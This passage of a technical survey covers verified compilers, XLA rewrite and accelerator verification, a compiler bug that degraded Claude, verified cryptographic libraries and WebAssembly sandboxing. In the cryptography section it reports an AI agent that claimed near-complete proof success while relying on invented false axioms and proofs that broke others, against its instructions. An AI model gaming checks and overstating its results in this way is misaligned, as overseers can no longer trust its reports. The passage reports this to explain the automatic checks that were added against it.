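The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which translates C into assembly code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Its main theorem, proved in Rocq, concerns a source program S and the compiled program T. In simplified form:

if S has no undefined behaviour and the compiler produces T without reporting an error, then behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S)

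A C program has undefined behaviour when it performs an operation to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. If S does this, the theorem guarantees nothing from that point on, so a verified compiler does not make buggy C safe. The relation is inclusion rather than equality because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as whether `f` or `g` runs first in `f() + g()`.

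CompCert's manual defines a program's behaviour as its input and output, its accesses to memory marked "volatile", and whether and how it ends. This definition excludes running time and memory use. A compiler could therefore turn a key comparison that always takes the same time into one that leaks the key through timing, and CompCert's correctness theorem would still hold.

As in seL4's refinement proof, a property proved for all behaviours of S carries over to T.

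### How CompCert's proofs fit together

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, through 8 intermediate languages that become steadily more like assembly. Some passes translate, some optimise, and some do both. Each language has a mathematical definition of what its programs do, and each pass has its own proof. If P₁ is the program after the first pass and P₁₅ the final assembly code, the proofs form a chain:

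behaviours(P₁₅) ⊆ … ⊆ behaviours(P₁) ⊆ behaviours(S)

Since S has no undefined behaviour and no pass adds any, the condition for each proof holds at every pass. Because each pass has its own proof, a change inside one pass leaves the other fourteen proofs intact.

Within a pass, the proof follows the structure of the program. The proof that the compiler translates `a + b` correctly starts from the assumption that it translates `a` and `b` correctly, and then covers only the addition. For register allocation, which decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers, an unverified algorithm instead produces an allocation for each program, and a verified checker accepts or rejects it.

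The proofs cover about 90% of CompCert's algorithms, including all optimisations. They leave out the preprocessor, some early simplification of the source code, the assembler and the linker. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) identifies other places where errors could lead to wrong code, including the definitions of C and assembly and the way CompCert calls unverified algorithms.

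### What random testing found

Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, generates random C programs. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and looked for differences in their output. By 2011 they had reported 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested had silently produced wrong code at least once.

CompCert's wrong-code errors included six in the front end, which nobody had verified. One affected this function, where `x` is an unsigned integer:

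```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the compiler's verified part to cover C's rules for converting between number types.

The testers also found that the definition of PowerPC assembly omitted a 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. The proof was valid for that definition, but CompCert could produce a nonexistent instruction, which the assembler rejected.

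About six processor-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the verified optimisation passes, which is strong evidence that the proof works. The errors that testing did find were outside what the proof covers, as one would expect.

### The speed of compiled code, and CakeML

On a 64-bit ARM processor, CompCert's code runs about 10% slower than code from GCC 11 at its first optimisation level. In older measurements on CompCert's website, its code was 15% slower than GCC 4's at the second level and 20% slower at the third. The gap is wider for matrix calculations because CompCert lacks loop optimisations. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) describes a modified CompCert with a formally verified optimisation that moves unchanging calculations out of loops, and reports a major gain on linear algebra. The slower code would hardly matter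 in a key store that handles a few requests a minute.

CakeML compiles a dialect of Standard ML, a programming language unrelated to machine learning. Its proof goes further than CompCert's, from source text to machine code, so CakeML needs no separate assembler. The developers also ran the compiler on itself inside the proof assistant HOL4, which gave them a verified binary. However, CakeML programs need a garbage collector, and very little infrastructure software uses the language. CompCert is more useful for existing systems because so many of them are written in C.

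### Checking each compilation instead

LLVM, the compiler infrastructure behind Clang, Rust and Swift, had about 2.6 million lines of C++ in 2021. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) considered a full proof impractical and instead built Alive2, a translation validation tool. It takes a function in LLVM's intermediate language before and after an optimisation and converts both versions into logical formulas. A solver then searches for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not, which would show that the optimisation is wrong.

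Consider an optimisation that replaces a multiplication with an addition:

before: b = 2 · a

after: b = a + a

Alive2 rejects this change because of `undef`, a special value LLVM uses for data such as uninitialised memory. Each read of `undef` can give a different number. The first version reads `a` once, so `b` is always even. The second reads it twice, so if `a` is `undef` it might get 3 and then 4, making `b` equal to 7, which the first version could never produce. The reverse replacement is correct because it only removes possible results.

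Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and found 47 bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by publication. They also found that different parts of LLVM assumed different meanings for the same instruction, which had caused miscompilations. The developers had to agree on one meaning before anyone could say which code was wrong.

Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss bugs that appear later. It also checks one integer width at a time and can run out of time on complex arithmetic. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which an AI model writes the hard parts of a proof or proposes a counterexample, and Lean checks the result. The tool settled 147 of 148 test cases, 74 of them correct optimisations and the rest incorrect. They included 10 correct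 optimisations on which Alive2 had timed out. The tool still handles only a restricted class of loops.

A validator also makes it safer to let an AI model optimise code. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, had a model propose one kind of rewrite and used Alive2 to accept or reject each proposal. They observed no changes in program meaning. However, Alive2 does not check whether a correct rewrite is worthwhile, and about 76% of the test programs ran slower than with the hand-written optimiser.

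Translation validation usually takes less work than building a verified compiler when a large compiler already exists and keeps changing, or when only a few programs need the guarantee. However, validation must be repeated for every compilation, and a program that the validator cannot handle gets no guarantee. A verified compiler takes far more work at the start, but its guarantee then covers every program it accepts.

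seL4 is a single small program. According to *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, a post on their forum, the seL4 developers once tried CompCert, but it made seL4 slower. CompCert's proof also uses a different logic from seL4's, so the developers could not be sure that C had the same meaning in both proofs. They chose to validate GCC's output instead.

### What a machine-learning compiler does

XLA is Google's compiler for its TPU chips and for other processors. TVM is an open-source alternative, and Triton compiles GPU kernels written in a Python-like language. MLIR is a toolkit for building such compilers. Their work includes three kinds of change, each of which can go wrong:

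- Graph rewriting treats the model as a network of operations on tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes, and replaces groups of operations with cheaper ones.
- Tiling splits a large operation into blocks that fit in fast memory. If a matrix has 1,000 rows and each tile has 128, the last tile has only 104 rows, and careless code will read past the end.
- Mapping replaces a block of work with the accelerator's own operations and arranges the data as the hardware expects.

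### Proving rewrite rules

XLA's algebraic simplifier has 175 rewrite rules, which its developers check with unit tests. A rule can pass such tests and still be wrong. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works on lists but fails on tables. One side of the rule keeps the first half of the data, and the other keeps every second element. Both sides then write zeros everywhere except in the first element of a list, or the first row and column of a table.

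For the list 5, 6, 7, 8, the first side keeps 5, 6 and the second keeps 5, 7. Both become 5, 0 after the zeros are filled in. If 5, 6, 7, 8 is instead the top row of a 4-by-4 table, all its elements have row index 0, so none of them is replaced with zero. The first side then gives a top row of 5, 6 and the second gives 5, 7.

Nobody can test every possible number of axes, so TensorRight calculates how many are enough. One of XLA's rules replaces two successive paddings, of widths l₁ and l₂, with a single padding:

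pad(pad(Y, l₁), l₂) = pad(Y, l₁ + l₂)

Whether an element of the result is padding or data depends on two conditions, each of which must hold on every axis. If a condition fails, one axis is enough to show it. Any counterexample with three or more axes therefore shrinks to one with two, by keeping one axis for each condition and dropping the rest. If the rule holds for one and two axes, it holds for any number. In general, for a rule that reads one tensor at n different positions and has m conditions, the sufficient number of axes is at most

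n(n − 1)/2 + m

or one, if the formula gives zero. An automated solver then checks the remaining cases for tensors of any size.

| Type of rule in XLA's simplifier | Rules | Expressible in TensorRight | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Exponentials, powers and similar | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums and other reductions | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Changes to data layout | 29 | 0 | 0 |
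| Other | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Total | 175 | 121 | 115 |

TensorRight proved 66% of the rules, and 108 of the 115 proofs took less than a second. Some of the proofs about sums needed hints from a person. The tool can also make a compiler more capable. XLA's developers had restricted one rule about padding before a convolution, writing in a code comment that "we cowardly refuse to think about" the general case. Arora and colleagues worked out a general version and proved it.

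These proofs treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so they don't cover rounding. They also apply only to the rules as the researchers wrote them in TensorRight's language, so they don't rule out mistakes in the C++ code that applies those rules inside XLA.

### From tiles to hardware instructions

*Teal* (2026) describes a compiler that generates tiled loops, while the programmer chooses the hardware instructions and states the dependencies between steps. Before generating code, the compiler uses a solver to check that every access stays in bounds, that data layouts match between instructions, and that the declared synchronisation is valid. These checks rule out many common errors but do not prove that the compiler itself is correct.

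*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that two groups have used Rocq to build verified optimising compilers for tensor and loop programs. Both compilers produce C or similar code. CompCert could in principle extend the guarantee to assembly, if it defines C the same way they do, but only for ordinary processors. Neither compiler's proof accounts for an accelerator's hardware.

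Gaonkar and colleagues address that last step with a framework called Bolt. One of their examples is a linear layer, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, on FlexASR, an open-source accelerator for speech recognition. The compiler's version has five loops. A handful of commands start the operation on the chip, but the hardware then performs 28 loops, nested up to seven deep, and moves data between several buffers. Bolt compares the two versions in three steps:

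1. The user rewrites the compiler's version until its loops match the hardware's calculation loops. The linear layer took 29 rewrites.
2. The user states which element of each tensor corresponds to which place in the hardware's memory.
3. Bolt combines both versions into one program and asks a solver to prove that their results agree.

The team tried to verify six mappings on two accelerators. It proved four at the sizes of the real hardware, three of them in five to seven minutes each and the fourth in almost six hours. It proved the other two, the linear layer and one version of convolution, only for scaled-down hardware. The solver reached the six-hour limit on the linear layer at full size and on the convolution at a size below that of the real chip. The proofs treat the accelerators' special number formats as unknown functions, so they establish that both sides of each mapping apply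 the same operations to the same data, but they don't check the arithmetic.

Neither accelerator is a GPU or a TPU. Gaonkar and colleagues chose them because formal descriptions of the hardware were available. They note that the steps TVM and MLIR use to support accelerators remain unverified.

### How a compiler fault degraded Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why some users had been getting worse answers from Claude. The causes were a routing error, a faulty server configuration, and a bug in XLA's compiler for TPUs.

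Claude samples each token from only the most probable candidates. The model calculated the probabilities in the 16-bit format bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits. A default setting let the XLA compiler convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different operations could then produce different results for which token was the most probable.

A token can disappear when two operations use different precision. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4010, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation finds the maximum in 32 bits and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability reaches that maximum, the top token is removed because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

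In December 2024, Anthropic first noticed that the most probable token could go missing when Claude was set to always choose it, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed.

The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The code used approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the k largest values but may get the smallest of those wrong. It worked correctly on CPUs, but on TPUs its output was occasionally very wrong, only with particular models and batch sizes. The TPU result could also change depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

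Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the bug. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the problem on that model. It then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. Its usual evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated wrong token.

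### Which methods would have caught it

A proof of the compiler would probably not have caught the precision mismatch. Anthropic concluded that XLA was behaving as intended, since the setting permits extra precision. A specification of XLA would have to permit it too, and the compiled code would satisfy that specification. The problem could have been exposed by an attempt to prove that Anthropic's sampling code always keeps the most probable token, whichever precision XLA picks for each operation.

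The top-k bug was a miscompilation, so a verified TPU compiler would have prevented it, provided the specification of approximate top-k required the largest value to be present. No such compiler exists. TensorRight would not have helped, because it verifies general rewrite rules, and the code worked on CPUs but failed on TPUs, which suggests that the fault was in the TPU-specific part of XLA. Bolt works closer to the hardware-specific level, but it would need a formal model of the TPU. It also checks each mapping separately, whereas this bug depended on the surrounding operations.

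Translation validation suits the failure best because it checks the complete program the compiler produced for a particular batch size. Alive2 itself would not be enough, since someone would have to define the meaning of TPU instructions and build a validator that could handle programs this large.

A much cheaper measure is to check the answer at run time:

largest selected value = largest value overall

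This check requires one extra pass over the probabilities and no knowledge of the compiler. Both sides have to use the same precision, or the check will encounter the original mismatch. Comparing TPU and CPU results across many batch sizes might also have revealed the bug before release. Neither measure would prove the compiler correct, and neither would have caught the routing error, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour.

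### What a verified compiler can build today

No verified compiler can build the main parts of a production AI stack. vLLM and PyTorch are mostly Python and C++, while CompCert accepts only C. Linux is largely in C but depends on GCC and Clang extensions that CompCert does not support. GPU kernels need a compiler that produces GPU code, which CompCert does not. Even for C programs, CompCert's guarantee applies only if it compiles the whole program, so the guarantee does not cover a program linked with a library built by GCC.

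That leaves small, self-contained C programs, such as the firmware of a server's management controller or the filter in a network gateway, and CompCert is mature enough to compile them. CompCert's project page reports that in March 2026 it qualified for use on a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, the first time developers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler as evidence towards certification. A key store on seL4 could use CompCert for the key-release program and translation validation for seL4 itself, but engineers would still have to check that the two proofs make compatible assumptions about how the program and seL4 interact.

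## Verified cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic code is the part of the stack where verified software is already in everyday use. AI clusters depend on cryptography to encrypt connections and stored weights and to check software before running it.

### Why researchers started with cryptography

Cryptographic code is small, and its specifications are unusually exact. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (September 2026) describes how Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified Microsoft's implementation of ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant encryption standard. The implementation has 2,349 lines of Rust, and the formal specification has 308. The team copied the specification almost line by line from the pseudocode in the official standard, but software such as vLLM has no comparable document.

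Mistakes also have serious consequences. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* warns that one arithmetic slip or missing bounds check can undermine a sound design. An incorrect change to Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used library, once made secret keys guessable. Many mistakes have little to do with mathematics. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) classified 37.2% of vulnerabilities in eight popular libraries as memory-safety errors and only 27.2% as cryptographic ones.

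### Three properties of one calculation

ML-KEM does its arithmetic modulo the prime 3329, so it must keep bringing results back into the range from 0 to 3328. Division is slow, so the code multiplies by a constant instead. Ho and colleagues give a simplified example in Rust, which looks like this in Python:

```
def reduce(x):
    k = (x * 1290168) >> 32
    return x - k * 3329
```

The constant is 2^32 / 3329, rounded up, and `>> 32` divides by 2^32 and drops the remainder, so multiplying x by the constant and then shifting approximates x / 3329. For x = 5000, k is 1 and the result is 5000 - 3329 = 1671.

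The functional-correctness theorem is:

if x < 6658, then reduce(x) = x mod 3329

This range is large enough for the sum of two reduced numbers. If a programmer mistakenly rounds the constant down to 1290167, `reduce(3329)` returns 3329 instead of 0, while the other 6,657 permitted inputs still give the right answer. A random test would probably miss the error. A programmer could test every input here, but that is impossible for elliptic-curve code, which often works with 255-bit numbers.

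The condition that x is below 6658 also matters. The product of two reduced numbers can exceed 11 million, and `reduce` happens to handle almost all such products correctly, but it fails for 1729 × 1729 = 2,989,441. In that case k is 898, and 898 × 3329 is one more than x, so the subtraction gives −1 instead of 3328. The unsigned integers in the Rust version cannot represent −1. If another function called `reduce` on a product, its proof would fail because the product is not always below 6658.

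Memory safety concerns the arrays that hold these numbers. ML-KEM's main transform works on 256 of them and repeatedly combines the elements at positions j and j + len. Its loops guarantee that

j + len < start + 2 · len ≤ 256

so every access stays inside the array.

The remaining property is that running time does not depend on secrets. A simpler way to reduce a sum is to subtract 3329 only if x is at least 3329. The processor then does different work for different values of x, so the code can leak a secret key through its timing, as `same` does. By contrast, `reduce` performs the same four operations for every x. Programmers call such code constant-time. For any two secrets s₁ and s₂ and the same public input p, it should satisfy

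trace(s₁, p) = trace(s₂, p)

where the trace lists the branches taken and the memory addresses used. Constant-time code must also avoid instructions whose duration depends on their operands, as division does on some processors.

Ho and colleagues proved that the Rust code is safe and correct, but they did not prove that it is constant-time. Because a compiler can turn constant-time code into code that is not, Microsoft tests the compiled programs for leaks instead. A proof about the machine code would give a stronger guarantee than testing. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, a paper by Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues that was partly written at AWS, develops a method for proving such properties of assembly code.

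### The main libraries

HACL* showed that verified cryptography could replace existing code. Its developers wrote it in F*, a language for both programs and proofs, and translated it into C. "Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F*" (2017) describes an early version with four algorithms. That version could replace the popular library Sodium without changes to the applications that used it. The proofs cover memory safety and functional correctness. F*'s type checker also rejects source code that branches on a secret or uses one as an array index. EverCrypt, from the same research project, adds verified assembly code and selects the fastest version for each processor. Firefox and Python both include code from HACL*.

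Fiat-Crypto generates arithmetic code for whatever prime an engineer chooses. Its developers proved the generator correct in Rocq, so a new prime does not need a new proof. Chrome uses some of this code through Google's BoringSSL library.

AWS-LC is Amazon's general-purpose cryptographic library, and s2n is its implementation of TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections. According to *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024), AWS and the verification company Galois verified C and x86 assembly code from these libraries without modifying it. Their tool, SAW, runs a program on symbols instead of numbers, as VOLTA does for GPU kernels, and compares the resulting formula with a specification. This works best for code whose loops have a fixed limit. AWS-LC also includes s2n-bignum, a collection of assembly routines for the large numbers in RSA and elliptic-curve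 cryptography. Its proofs, written in the proof assistant HOL Light, cover the machine code, so they don't depend on a compiler.

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library of Windows and Azure Linux. Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust, and Ho and colleagues verified 16,680 lines of the Rust code. About 45% of those lines are experimental code that Microsoft does not yet ship. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean functions without pointers, and AI agents write most of the proofs. Aeneas lets engineers keep the code they wrote, whereas earlier projects such as HACL* and Fiat-Crypto generated new code, which product engineers often distrust because they have to maintain it.

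| Library | What the proofs are about | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | F* source code | Translation to C, C compiler |
| Fiat-Crypto | Generated arithmetic code | Compiler |
| s2n-bignum | Machine code | Model of the processor |
| SymCrypt, Rust parts | Rust source code | Rust compiler, translation to Lean, models of special processor instructions |

### Speed against unverified code

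Cryptography is the clearest case in which verified code runs as fast as unverified code. *The Last Mile* (2019) notes that HACL*'s C code can match the fastest unverified C, but only when compiled with an unverified compiler. CompCert would remove the need to trust the compiler, but it produces slower code. Verifying assembly directly avoids this tradeoff, since engineers can tune the instructions by hand and then verify the result.

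Verified code can be faster than the code it replaces. Ho and colleagues report that their Rust code is generally faster than SymCrypt's C. They also wrote an experimental version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, that processes four inputs at once. In another version, they merged the function's steps into one long loop body with hundreds of operations on 25 numbers. A reviewer reading such code would struggle to confirm that it matches the standard's bit-by-bit description. A proof can confirm this instead, which lets engineers use optimisations that might otherwise be too risky.

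### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

A proof that a library computes SHA-3 correctly does not show that a protocol using SHA-3 keeps messages secret. Google DeepMind connected the two levels for Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system of AI agents that proved security properties of Signal's own library, libsignal, in its compiled form for 64-bit Arm processors. The proofs establish, among other things:

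- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: the conversation becomes secure again after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device's keys.
- Authentication: each side can verify whom it is talking to.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean in four weeks. Lean checks the proofs, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the meaning of Arm instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's account that human experts reviewed every specification. The team found no new vulnerabilities. When it restored two old bugs, the agents proved each buggy version insecure.

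EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the whole library, and exclude key generation. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that they also exclude group chats, the phone apps and side channels. The proofs assume that the underlying cryptographic algorithms are secure.

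AI clusters mostly use TLS rather than Signal, so this result doesn't protect them directly. But it suggests that a similar proof for a TLS library is feasible.

### Where an AI cluster uses cryptography

Cryptography protects an AI cluster in four main places:

- Connections: TLS encrypts prompts and answers on their way between the user and the cluster, and often traffic between internal services as well.
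- Stored weights: encryption makes a stolen disk or backup useless without the key.
- Software: servers and GPUs check digital signatures before they run firmware or updates.
- Attestation: a signed report identifies the software that a machine has loaded.

A bug in encryption code can expose model weights or a user's data. A bug in signature checking can be worse, because it could let an attacker install malicious firmware or forge an attestation report. Verified code already exists for much of this work. For example, SymCrypt's verified Rust code supports quantum-resistant TLS connections, although some of it is experimental.

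The largest data flows in a cluster are often unencrypted. PyTorch's distributed computing functions send gradients and intermediate results between servers unencrypted for speed and leave it to the operator to isolate the network. The H100's NVLink connections within a server are unencrypted too. An attacker who gets into the training network could therefore read or alter gradients without breaking any cryptography, and verifying the cluster's TLS library would not prevent this.

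### Defects in libraries advertised as verified

The most detailed public evidence of defects comes from the dispute over Cryspen's libraries. *Verification Theatre* (2026), by Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two of them, libcrux and hpke-rs, including nine in unverified code. One was a byte-order error between different versions of the code, which caused real decryption failures in Signal. Another was a missing mandatory check on X25519, a common method for agreeing on a key.

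A third bug could make the software reuse a nonce, a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. An integer counter overflowed, so old values could return. Many ciphers combine a message m with a stream of bits z derived from the key and nonce, using the exclusive-or operation ⊕. If two messages share a nonce, they also share z:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ z) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ z) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

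An eavesdropper who combines two messages encrypted with the same secret stream cancels out the stream. If the eavesdropper knows one message, they can then recover the other. Even a cipher with a perfect proof can leak data this way, because reusing the stream is a mistake in the code that calls the cipher.

Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified parts such as wrappers and interfaces, but maintains that large verified components have remained free of them. Symbolic Software rejects this defence in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). By April it had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) lists wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms among the causes. A proof assistant accepts axioms without proof, so one false axiom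 can lead it to accept a false theorem.

The two sides disagree partly about whether an error in the specification counts as a bug in verified code, though the result for users is the same either way. They agree that many of the bugs were in unverified code around the verified part, which matches what testers found with lean-zip and CompCert.

AI agents can also introduce unsound axioms. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, had agents rebuild the proof of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library used in Signal. An early run reported success on 97.1% of the verification conditions. The researchers audited it and found 11 proofs that relied on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of them false for some inputs. Another 5 proofs had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. The agent's instructions had prohibited both, but no program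 enforced the rules. The team added automatic checks that reject invented axioms and any proof that breaks another part of the library. With these checks, the agents completed a full proof in 11.4 hours.

### When the algorithm itself is weak

All the library proofs above have roughly this form:

for every input x, code(x) = standard(x)

Correctness proofs for cryptographic libraries show that the code computes what the standard defines, but not that the standard's algorithm is hard to break. Confidence in the algorithm's security comes mainly from years of failed attempts to break it.

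On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in any implementation, so if one affects an algorithm in HACL* or AWS-LC, the verified code is as vulnerable as any other correct implementation.

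The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timeline of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that in the US government's first warnings, on 2 December, three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice from the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat". Without the algorithms' names, an operator can't tell which of a cluster's connections or signatures are at risk.

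According to the joint statement, the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, because these are based on different mathematics. They include ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. Encrypted connections that carry model weights are an urgent case for AI developers, because an attacker can record the traffic now and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical.

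Verification can help with the move to post-quantum cryptography, which requires a lot of new code in a short time. Ho and colleagues first needed about six months to verify one part of ML-KEM. With AI agents, they can now specify, write and verify another algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. Apple has also published proofs for its versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to Reinhardt, a technology writer.

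Post-quantum algorithms can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic described an attack discovered by AI that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in production use. One safeguard for key exchange is to combine an older method with ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both to read the traffic.

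## WebAssembly and software fault isolation for running untrusted code

AI services often run programs their operators have never seen. A chatbot may answer a question about a spreadsheet by writing a Python program and running it. Agents call tools and plug-ins from outside developers, and some platforms let customers upload their own functions. Any of these programs may be faulty or malicious, so the service has to confine them without knowing what they do.

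Systems usually isolate untrusted programs by giving each one its own process or virtual machine, but switching between processes is slow. Yedidia and Garfinkel (2025), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, measured 6.8 microseconds per switch on a Pixel 7 phone. Software fault isolation instead inserts checks into untrusted code to confine it to one memory region inside a shared process. A call into such a sandbox took 23 nanoseconds on the same phone.

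This difference matters only when calls are frequent. In a hypothetical case, a customer's function scores 100,000 candidate tokens, one call at a time. The sandbox would add 2.3 milliseconds to a 30-millisecond token step. A separate process, with two switches per call, would add about 1.4 seconds. If the function scored the whole list in one call, either delay would be negligible.

### Masking an address

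Suppose the sandbox is a 4 GiB region that starts at address 0x1000000000, and the program tries to read address 0x25DEADBEEF, which lies outside it. Before the read, an inserted instruction keeps the last 32 bits of the address (eight hexadecimal digits) and replaces the rest with those of the region:

safe address = base + (address mod 2^32)

0x1000000000 + 0xDEADBEEF = 0x10DEADBEEF

A 32-bit number is always less than 4 GiB, so the result is always inside the region. An address already inside the region stays the same. The mask raises no error for an address outside the region, so a faulty program may damage its own data, but it can't access anyone else's.

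The program must also be unable to skip the mask. Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, solves this on 64-bit Arm processors by reserving registers. Here `x21` holds the base and `x1` the program's address:

```
add x18, x21, w1, uxtw   // x18 = base + last 32 bits of x1
ldr x0, [x18]            // read from x18
```

Only a masking instruction may change `x18`, so `x18` always points into the region, and even a jump straight to the second line is harmless. Jumps to computed addresses get the same mask. An eight-byte read that starts at the region's last byte would run past the end, so the system leaves the neighbouring addresses unmapped, and the processor stops the program if it touches them.

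### WebAssembly's rules

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that browser makers designed for running untrusted code. Compilers for C, Rust, Go and many other languages can produce it, and an engine such as Wasmtime translates it into machine code. Fastly and Cloudflare use it to run many customers' programs in one process. Firefox uses it to isolate libraries that render fonts and decode audio, and the same method would also suit the image and audio decoders that prepare input for an AI model.

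A WebAssembly program, called a module, keeps its data in linear memory, a single array of bytes numbered from 0. The array contains no machine code, return addresses or host data. In the standard 32-bit version, each access adds a 32-bit address x to a fixed 32-bit offset d, so

x + d < 2^32 + 2^32 = 8 GiB

An engine for 32-bit WebAssembly can reserve 8 GiB of addresses, make at most the first 4 GiB usable and leave the rest unmapped as guard pages. Every access then either lands in the module's memory or stops the module, so the engine doesn't need to check bounds. 64-bit WebAssembly allows larger memories, but no guard region can cover every 64-bit address, so the engine has to check bounds explicitly.

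WebAssembly also restricts calls. To call a function chosen at run time, a module gives the function's index in a table, and the engine checks that the index is valid and that the function has the expected parameter and return types. A module can reach anything outside itself only through imports. It can't make system calls and can call only the host functions its owner has supplied, so a module with no imports can't open a file or a network connection.

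These rules protect the host from the module, but a C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overflow a buffer within its own memory, as Fink, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cage*.

### Four ways to check the translation

The rules hold only if the engine's compiler translates them correctly. *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2024) describes a bug in Cranelift, Wasmtime's compiler, on x86 processors. In one kind of address calculation, the compiled code cut a number to 32 bits before multiplying it by eight instead of afterwards. The result could be up to eight times too large for the sandbox, so a module could read and write memory 6 to 34 GB away. The developers have fixed the bug.

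One response is to prove the compiler. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, did this for vWasm, which they wrote in F*. In simplified form, their theorem about the compiled code is:

if the starting state is safe, the state after n steps is safe, for every n

A state is safe if the program has not yet accessed memory outside its allocation. vWasm's theorem covers malicious input programs, whereas CompCert's theorem guarantees nothing once a C program has undefined behaviour. vWasm's theorem does not guarantee that the compiled program computes the right answer. Random testing exposed more than 15 errors of that kind, none of which threatened the sandbox.

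Code from vWasm ran 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than code from other WebAssembly compilers because vWasm's unverified front end has a simple register allocator and few optimisations. Switching off the pass that adds the sandbox checks changed the running time by only 0.2%. The developers could improve the front end without changing the proof.

The same team's rWasm translates each module into Rust and forbids Rust's `unsafe` features, so the Rust compiler enforces memory safety. Developing rWasm took one person-month, compared with two person-years for vWasm. Its code ran on average 3% to 26% slower than code from three established runtimes, and a fourth runtime was nearly twice as fast as rWasm.

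However, rWasm users have to trust the whole Rust compiler, including LLVM. Bosamiya and colleagues reply that Rust's developers treat any hole in the language's safety as a security flaw. That is reassuring for code written in good faith, but here an attacker may choose the program, and Yedidia notes that LLVM's designers did not build it to withstand malicious input. Compilation also took 137 seconds on average in the rWasm team's tests, which is too long for a user waiting for a chatbot to run a ten-line program.

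A checker can instead inspect the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* ("trust, but verify"), Johnson, Thien and colleagues present VeriWasm, a checker for x86 code produced by the Lucet compiler. It works out which registers are guaranteed to hold the base of linear memory and which are guaranteed to hold numbers below 2^32, and rejects any memory access that doesn't combine the two correctly. Similar analyses cover the stack, global variables and jumps. The team proved in Rocq that a model of the checker never accepts an unsafe program.

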